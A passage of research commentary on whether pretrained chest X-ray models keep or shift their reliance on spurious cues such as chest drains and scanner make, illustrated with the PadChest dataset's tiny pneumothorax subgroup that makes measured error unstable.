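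The theorem shows only that such harm is possible for some omitted group. To show that reliance had moved, researchers would have to test the same series of models on an old attribute and a new one, and find that the gap shrank for the old one but persisted or grew for the new one. The X-ray studies do not make this comparison, and their results for drains show that reliance persisted rather than moved. The results so far better fit a simpler account, in which a pretrained model has useful core features but the final step still favors whatever cue predicts the label in its own data. That account does not cover the models that Sourget and colleagues tested with prompts alone, whose reliance on drains must come from pretraining.

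Testing new attributes is difficult because the groups that matter may hardly appear in the data. PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, contains images from two makes of scanner. In the training data that Pedersen and colleagues used, the odds of pneumothorax are nearly eight times as high for images from one make as for images from the other, so a model could use the scanner as a cue. The test set has almost 22,000 images, but only four show a pneumothorax and come from the make where it is less common, so a single mistake would change the measured error in that group by 25 percentage points.
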